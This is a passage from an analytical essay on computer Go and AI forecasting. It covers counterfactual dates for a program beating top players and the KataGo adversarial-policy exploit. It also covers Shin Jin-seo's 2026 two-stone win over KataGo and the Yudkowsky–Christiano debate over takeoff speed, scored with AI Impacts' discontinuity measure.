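| The pace Coulom's forecast implies | 0.35 | Mid-2023 |

Without DeepMind, the win would most plausibly have come in 2018, though any year from 2017 to 2021 would be unsurprising. A win in 2017 is less likely because Zen was only just reaching the level of the best professionals in March of that year, even with DeepMind's published methods. A win as late as 2024 would require neural networks to have improved Go programs very slowly, but two programs had already made quick gains with them by January 2016.

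The estimate is uncertain, partly because it starts from a single game. If Zen was really one stone weaker, the date at Grace's pace moves to September 2019. The game is more likely to overstate Zen's strength than understate it, because Kobayashi was 63 and well past his best. The assumption of steady progress may also be wrong, since the value network added about two stones to AlphaGo's strength in DeepMind's own tests. The gap could have closed almost at once if someone else had invented the value network in 2016; otherwise, Zen might have stopped improving again, as programs had between 2012 and 2015.

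On the central estimate, DeepMind brought the win forward by about two and a half years. Coulom's guess was eight years too late, and most of that error would have remained without DeepMind, because neural networks improved programs far faster than he expected.

Even without DeepMind, another company could have built a winning program. Facebook had started on Darkforest before AlphaGo's first match became public, and it could have assigned fifteen people to the project. If no large company had taken an interest, the last stones of improvement would probably have depended on a few people with a few graphics cards, and a win around 2020 or later seems more likely.

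### Two different questions about the same date

When Coulom predicted ten years, he may have assumed that only hobbyists and academics would work on Go programs. A forecast of the first win by anyone can't be later than that, and it could be much earlier, because a company could start working on Go at any time.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that small groups need ten years, and that a company's team would need three years from the day it starts. The chance that a company starts in any given year then determines the forecast:

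| Chance that a company starts each year | Median wait for a win |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years |
| 10% | 9.6 years |
| 20% | 6.1 years |
| 30% | 4.9 years |
| It has already started | 3 years |

If there is a 20% chance each year that a company starts work on Go, for example, there is an even chance that one starts within 3.1 years, and its team then needs three more. Ignoring companies makes little difference to a forecast if they are unlikely to join in, but a moderate yearly chance shortens the wait by several years.

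Extrapolations from past games depended on the same unstated assumption about resources. The Go programs that played professionals up to March 2015 came from individuals, small companies or university groups, so the measured improvement of one stone a year was the rate of progress with those resources. Even a perfect extrapolation would have predicted only how fast small groups would improve their programs.

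There were signs in 2014 that a company might take up computer Go. IBM had done the same with chess, Google bought DeepMind that year, and DeepMind employed Silver, who had published on computer Go for years. Silver later said that the AlphaGo project began around 2014, so DeepMind may already have been working on it when Levinovitz asked Coulom that March for the forecast that AlphaGo would prove wrong.

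## How many years did the goal take, and when was it met?

Computers took about 48 years to reach top-level play, counting from Albert Zobrist's program of 1968 to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Other reasonable start and end dates give anything from 30 to 52 years. The count could start with I. J. Good's article of January 1965, or around 1985, when the Ing Foundation began offering prizes to programs that beat its young players. It could end in October 2015, when AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional in an even match, or in May 2017, when it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

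| Start | Fan Hui, October 2015 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Ke Jie, May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's article, January 1965 | 51 years | 51 years | 52 years |
| Zobrist's program, 1968 | 47 years | 48 years | 49 years |
| Ing Prize, about 1985 | 30 years | 31 years | 32 years |

The choice of end date matters little, because all three matches fall within 19 months. The starting dates are 20 years apart.

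Counting from 1968 suits the question most people have in mind, which is how long programmers needed once they had begun. That date is uncertain because D. Lefkovitz may have written a Go program in 1960, which would make the answer 56 years. No record of that program's games survives, however, whereas Zobrist's program beat a person. Good's article is a better starting point for measuring how long the problem stayed open after a scientist had explained it to the public.

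If the count starts with the Ing Foundation's first prize offer, October 2015 is the best end date. The foundation's largest prize was for winning without a handicap against players about as strong as an amateur 6-dan, some three stones weaker than the top players. Crazy Stone and Zen still could not beat an amateur of that rank in 2014 and 2015, but then AlphaGo beat a professional. A program strong enough for the prize therefore appeared about 30 years after the first offer and 15 years after the foundation stopped holding the matches.

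By May 2017, a program had beaten the best player alive. Lee was one of the strongest players in 2016, but a sceptic could still have named someone better.

### How long programs spent between beginner and champion

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimated that programs took less than 19 years to get from the first attempt, in 1968, to the level of a human beginner. It estimated that they then took more than 30 years to reach superhuman play, in 2017.

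The first figure is only an upper limit, because it comes from the earliest data in Grace's collection and AI Impacts had not looked closely at older programs. According to older records, Jon Diamond's program had passed beginner level by 1973, so programs took at most about five years to reach that level, which leaves at least 44 years for the rest.

AI Impacts chose 2017 by combining two results. AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie that May, but three games do not prove that it was the better player. In October DeepMind published results for a newer version, which had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, the newer one should beat him more than half the time. An 89% win rate is a lead of 363 Elo points, which offsets the deficit implied by an 11% win rate against Ke. A program with only an 11% chance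 in each game would have won all three about once in 750 tries.

The argument combines a result between programs with a result against a person, and a program's advantage over other programs tends to shrink against people. But AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins around the start of 2017 support the same year without combining results. Even a program with a 95% chance of winning each game would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 60. Those games were fast, though, which favours a computer.

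Programs spent most of the time between beginner and champion level on the lower part of that range. By March 2014, when Crazy Stone stood at about 5½ on Wedd's scale, they had climbed about 34 grades from the absolute beginner's level of 30 kyu. That took 46 years, or three quarters of a grade a year. The remaining 3½ stones took two years. An amateur 1 dan player would have seen an even faster change, because the best programs were about equal to that player at the end of 2008 and stronger than everyone about eight years later.

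### Beating KataGo without playing well

If "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program, 2017 may be too early. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary program trained solely to beat KataGo, David Wu's open-source program. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the copy did not learn from these games, the adversary could keep exploiting any blunder it found.

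An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. It did this mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding the ring from outside and capturing it. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A plausible explanation is that KataGo's network passes information from point to point, so it may count the same empty points more than once around a ring.

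Amateurs can easily beat the adversary, even though its 97% win rate implies a lead of about 600 Elo points, which would make it by far the strongest Go player in the world. The Elo formula fails here because it depends on a single number being enough to describe a player's strength.

The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. In a report by The Asia Business Daily, he says that intermediate amateurs could learn the method, and that the AI missed dangers "that a human would easily notice". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author, says in the same report that the flaw might point to fundamental defects in deep learning. One kind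 of mistake in one game is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but defences have not removed the mistake.

The researchers found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of his co-authors tried three defences: training KataGo on hand-made positions like those that had fooled it, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, most of them with new variations on the ring.

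AlphaGo may well have had the same flaw, since the attack carried over easily to similar programs. Nobody could check, because DeepMind never released it. Lee Sedol had five games against a program whose current version he had never seen, while the adversary had as many games as it needed against a copy that never changed. Jean-loup Gailly had the same kind of advantage over Handtalk in 1998. A person who knew the attack in March 2016 might have beaten AlphaGo, which would have delayed its win. But AlphaGo won a formal match of even games, which is the goal as defined here.

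### Shin Jin-seo and the two stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean 9-dan ranked first in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in a formal match in Seoul, receiving a two-stone handicap in every game. The headlines of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 김 (2026), *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, omit the handicap, though 김's article mentions it. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, put the handicap in the headline and called Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

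| Game | Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo | Resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin | 4½ points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin | 11½ points | 221 |

The handicap put Shin about 18½ points ahead before KataGo had moved, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which drew on the South Korean news agency Yonhap. By Wedd's rule, two handicap stones are worth three times the komi, or 19½ points with South Korea's komi of 6½. 김 reports instead that KataGo received 18½ points of komi, but that would have cancelled the handicap almost exactly, and computer estimates gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. The report is probably a garbled version of the same figure.

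Shin also had far more time. He had five hours for each game, followed by one 30-second period, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo played 145 moves, so it used at most 48 minutes, and Shin had about five times as long.

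KataGo ran on a system that the Go website Tygem had set up with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Nvidia released that card in 2020, so the organisers could have given KataGo a much faster machine.

None of the accounts describes anything like the ring attack. In the first game KataGo surprised Shin in the opening. His estimated chance of winning began to fall after move 70, and by move 102 he was behind. For the second game he changed his approach and chose Mi's flying dagger, one of the longest standard corner sequences in Go. It ran to move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

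This worked until a fight broke out in the centre. At move 160 Shin cut off some white stones and increased his lead from 6 points to 8, but his estimated chance of winning fell from 99% to 98% because the cut made the position more complicated. It later dropped to 89% before he found the right moves. In the third game he avoided fights, built a large territory across the top and centre, and kept counting the score until the end. He said afterwards that it had been hard to give up his usual style and play defensively. He also thought KataGo's pursuit of perfect moves was a weakness, because it did not gamble when behind.

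The handicap stones put Shin about 18½ points ahead at the start, and he won the second game by 4½ points and the third by 11½. KataGo therefore gained about 14 points on him in one game and 7 in the other. The comparison is a little unfair to Shin, since a player who is well ahead gives up points for safety, but it gives no reason to think he would have won without the stones. Even Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the match and on whether people are closing the gap, says that humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. It describes the stones and the extra time as a way to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

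Most people in the Go world had expected less of the world's top-ranked player, who beat AI with a two-stone handicap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites Yonhap's report that one win would have counted as a success, and the newspaper Chosun Ilbo's view that KataGo had been overwhelming in earlier two-stone games against professionals. Lee Sedol told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that since retiring he had never played AI in an even game and still lost with two stones.

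Professionals needed more help in fast games. In April 2026 an AI program played an exhibition against professionals who had five minutes each, then three 30-second periods. xela (2026), in *Code Name*, a discussion on a Go forum, counted the results:

| Handicap stones | Games | Professionals' wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

These seven games suggest that the professionals needed four or five stones, at least twice as many as Shin. Shin was probably stronger than most of them, and he had hours to think. Three games are also a small sample. If KataGo won 70% of its two-stone games against Shin on average, he would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

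Suppose, though, that the two were evenly matched at two stones. At the usual 230 Elo points per stone, the handicap would be worth about 345 points, and KataGo would win 88% of even games. That is probably too low, because a program gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start. Between two players as strong as that program, the handicap is therefore worth about 800 points, or more than 500 per stone. At that rate KataGo would win about 99% of even games.

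In 2017, DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee. At 230 points per stone, that lead is more than six stones, so it would be strange for a person to need only two stones against a strong program nine years later. The larger figure of more than 500 points per stone makes this less puzzling, because it reduces the lead to less than three stones.

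## What does the Go case show about forecasting AI?

On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that far more powerful AI might arrive soon. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long argued that AI could leap past human abilities with little warning, and had told people privately that a neural program playing Go well above trend would worry him. Deep Blue had not worried him, but people learn Go largely by intuition, and now a learning program had done something similar. He took this as a hint that human intelligence is less complicated than it looks, and as evidence against the idea that AI always improves smoothly.

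He accepted the Nature paper's figure of at least a decade for the size of the break, although it came from Coulom's guess, not a measured trend.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument over how suddenly AI will advance to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did, with many people improving many technologies over decades. By 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was defending his own version of the gradual view. AlphaGo mattered to this dispute because if one laboratory could suddenly pull far ahead in Go, one might do the same with AI in general.

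### A sudden jump or a neglected field?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued online in September 2021 about what the Go case shows. Yudkowsky's best point was that gradual progress in the ingredients does not guarantee gradual progress in the results. He said AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, yet broke the trend in playing strength. Someone could have followed every ingredient and still not have predicted the jump.

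Christiano replied that this is what happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. A field that few people have worked on still has easy improvements to make, so money and staff bring quick gains. He thought the resulting jump was worth "a few years" of progress. He did not expect the same with general AI, because companies would already be spending enormous sums on it and would have made the easy improvements.

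Go supports only half of this argument. It is a good example of a neglected field moving quickly once a company arrives, but it gives no evidence that many groups will be working on the technology behind general AI beforehand. Yudkowsky argued that the decisive technique might come from a small part of a huge industry, where someone could invest a billion dollars before anybody else had invested a hundred million. Something similar happened in Go. By 2014 many researchers were working on neural networks for images, but hardly anyone was using them to play Go.

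Christiano's claim that progress looks smooth once we account for effort is also less solid than it sounds. He proposed plotting Elo ratings against research spending and expected the curve to support his claim, but he admitted that he did not know in detail what had happened in board games. Neither of them had such a plot, and spending on Go programs before AlphaGo would be hard to reconstruct because hobbyists did much of the work in their spare time.

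### Christiano's sums

A week later Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject. (Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, mostly tried to find out where the other two disagreed.) This time Christiano did the arithmetic:

1. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and they were at amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012.
2. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, about four years later. One of those stones came from its bigger computer.
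3. That put it within one or two stones of the best people, and still more computing power would cover the rest.

On these figures, beating Lee Sedol was close to the trend. Christiano thought the real surprise was the later AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero. He put it about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because games between versions of a program exaggerate its gains. Over the conversation, his estimate of how far ahead of the trend it was rose from five or six years to about ten.

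Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and that anyone who converts it into something else after the event may have found the one scale on which history looks predictable. He called going from amateur 5-dan to professional 9-dan in four years "a HELL of a leap". He also reasonably doubted that the programs had really been 5-dan, since their KGS ranks probably overstated their strength.

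Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph dated from before AlphaGo. The graph's date answers the charge that his data relied on hindsight, but doesn't show that he made the forecast in advance. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said at the time that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano went to search his old comments, but the conversation moved on without his presenting such a prediction. Yudkowsky also did not recall AI researchers announcing a year ahead that they were aiming to beat the champions. Hiroshi Yamashita had done roughly that in 2011, but few people paid attention.

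Yudkowsky also misremembered the forecasts for the Lee match. He recalled that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance. But on the day before the match, the forecast for AlphaGo was 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, a similar site. Both had been fairly steady for weeks. The Fan Hui result was a shock, but once it was public, people who regularly made numerical forecasts correctly favored AlphaGo.

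Christiano and Yudkowsky did not agree on a bet that day. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, and complained that Yudkowsky was claiming a better record without making predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky replied that he could not have named Go in 2015 as the trend that was about to break. He could only say that some trends would break, so he would need to bet on a collection of them. Cotra pointed out that this could still be tested by counting the breaks.

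He did make one prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a task to beating every human at it would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano thought that programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur to best in the world at both games. That is wrong for Go, where programs reached amateur 1 dan at the end of 2008 and beat Lee a little over seven years later. But Christiano also expected later tasks to take years, not decades, so the two had nothing to bet on.

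### How many years of progress came at once?

A more systematic way to settle such arguments is the test in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It takes a record, such as the longest bridge or the fastest Atlantic crossing, and measures how far each new entry is ahead of the earlier trend:

$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{\text{new level} - \text{last level}}{\text{past gain per year}} - \text{years since the last level}$$

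Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now jumps to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more substantial, and one of a hundred years or more large.

Chess had no jump close to that size. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies the test to the best rating on a Swedish list of chess programs at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The biggest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. Part of it came from a change of computers, because the testers moved some programs to a faster machine at about the time that a strong new version of the program Rybka took the lead.

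Go is not among the 21 cases that AI Impacts has completed. *Discontinuous Progress* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, which describes recent Go AI as a particularly important case to check. The data in the earlier sections are enough for a rough check. The table uses Wedd's scale for handicap stones, DeepMind's ratings for Elo, and Christiano's 200 points a year as the past rate of gain. It dates the version of Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested to March 2015.

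| Measure | Last level | New level | Past gain per year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGS rank | Zen, 6 dan, 2012 | Zen, 7 dan, January 2016 | 1 grade | −3 |
| Handicap stones | DolBaram, 5½, March 2015 | AlphaGo, 10, March 2016 | 1 stone | 3½ |
| Handicap stones | DolBaram, 5½, March 2015 | AlphaGo, 10, March 2016 | 0.35 stone | 12 |
| Elo | Crazy Stone, 1929, March 2015 | AlphaGo, 3144, October 2015 | 200 points | 5½ |
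| Elo | Crazy Stone, 1929, March 2015 | AlphaGo, 3739, March 2016 | 200 points | 8 |
| Elo | Crazy Stone, 1929, March 2015 | AlphaGo Zero, 5185, October 2017 | 200 points | 14 |

The answer ranges from three years late to 14 years early. The KGS row is the least useful because it reflects only Zen's performance, and no KGS rank for AlphaGo is on record. But anyone following computer Go through KGS ranks in January 2016 would have seen the field as behind schedule.

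The two rows for handicap stones describe the same games and differ only in the past rate of progress. At Grace's rate of one stone a year, the jump is 3½ years, well short of substantial. At the slower rate that Coulom's ten-year forecast implied, it is 12 years. The four-stone matches of 2012 to 2015, taken at face value, show no progress, so the past rate would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

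Handicap stones also stop working as a measure near the top of the game. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026, which puts KataGo at about 10½ on Wedd's scale. The trend of one stone a year from March 2015 would have put programs at about 17 by then. Even the four or five stones that professionals needed in the fast games of April 2026 would put programs at only about 13. By this measure, programs were ahead of trend when they beat Lee and have since fallen years behind it, presumably because even perfect play is only so much stronger than that of the best humans. Yudkowsky suspected something like this in 2021. He was astonished to hear that DeepMind's later program was eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, and said he would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could not beat Lee after giving him nine stones.

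Elo has the opposite fault. Ratings kept climbing because each of DeepMind's programs beat the one before, whether or not it improved as much against people. Better hardware also inflates them. Crazy Stone might have gained about 520 points on a computer like AlphaGo's, which would cut the jump of October 2015 from 5½ years of progress to about three.

The 14 years in the last row did not arrive at once, either. The test compares each new record with the one just before it, and DeepMind published ratings for four versions:

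| Step | Elo gained | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,215 | 5.5 |
| To the version that beat Lee, March 2016 | 595 | 2.6 |
| To AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 1,119 | 4.8 |
| To AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 327 | 0.9 |

No single step reaches ten years, so Go, like chess, fails the strict test when measured by Elo. If DeepMind had kept everything secret until October 2017, the same progress would have counted as one jump of 14 years. Under this definition, whether a technology advanced suddenly depends on how often a laboratory publishes, and it shouldn't.

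The biggest change was in the speed of progress. Programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, but AlphaGo gained about 1,400 a year from October 2015 to January 2017. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* suggests that the real disagreement is about whether progress comes from existing systems moving along their own curve or from new systems on a much steeper one. On that question, Go favours Yudkowsky. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts pages on chess and Go, replied there that by discontinuities she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. By her definition, the relevant measure is the first AlphaGo's lead, which was three to six years.

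Outside games, too, whether progress looks sudden can depend on the measure. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Christiano called nuclear weapons the most extreme case of sudden progress he found plausible, and noted that the project took years of work and cost tens of billions of dollars.

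### Why one case is weak evidence

AlphaGo is a poor sample for judging AI forecasts because people remember it for being a surprise. Chess took longer than expected, since the champion-level program that Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 would arrive within ten years took forty. Looking only at famous surprises would make forecasters seem always wrong, and would not show how often they are.

AI Impacts came closest to counting such jumps. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a clear jump of a hundred years or more. This is weaker support for Yudkowsky than it may seem, because the researchers chose trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, and they describe the result as a loose upper limit. Many of the trends also run for centuries, so the chance that a given trend jumps in a given decade is far smaller than 20 in 38.

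Go also suits a learning program unusually well. The rules never change, a computer can play both sides, and the winner is certain at the end. This let AlphaGo Zero learn from 29 million games in 40 days. A program that drives a car can't generate its own traffic as easily, and nobody can score a translation by counting points. Christiano observed in 2021 that translation and self-driving cars had made slow progress with no big jumps. That may be partly because they lack Go's advantages, and not only because more people were working on them.

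A forecast can also be off by many more years than the technology jumps ahead of its trend. If the long-run trend was a stone a year, AlphaGo's jump accounts for only about 1½ of the eight years in Coulom's error. The rest came from his expecting slower progress than that trend. The split depends on which trend one uses, but much of what people remember as a sudden jump in AI seemed sudden because Coulom's forecast was cautious.

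### What later forecasts add

In the spring of 2016, just after the Lee match, Katja Grace and several colleagues surveyed a large group of AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. They noted that Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034.

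The survey's question was much better than the one Levinovitz asked Coulom. Many people answered it, and each gave the date by which they thought a task had an even chance of being feasible. The survey also made clear who would be working on the problem, because it counted a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Ten years later the forecast still stands, as no program appears to have met the condition. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games, almost a hundred times the allowance, and even AlphaGo learned to predict moves from 160,000 human games, more than three times the allowance. But this is weak support for the researchers' judgement, because laboratories have had little reason to try. The definition made the question clear but hard to score, because we don't know whether something was feasible if nobody attempted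 it.

EfficientZero, a program announced in 2021, reached human level on many Atari video games after about two hours of play on each. That November, Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their argument over this result. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of current AI, since DeepMind had put serious effort into the same problem. The defence that the field had been neglected is weaker here than it was for Go.

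The best recent check on AI forecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which in 2025 scored predictions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists had estimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by mid-2025, and how likely it was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, by 2025. Programs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

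Like Coulom, these forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but they had less excuse. In 2014 a forecaster could reasonably overlook the chance that a rich company would take up Go. By 2022 rich companies were already competing to build language models. The forecasters' error suggests that asking who might invest is not enough, though doing so would have helped Coulom a great deal. The error doesn't prove that progress departed from its earlier trend, since they may have expected a slowdown that never came.

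In November 2021, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought gold unlikely.
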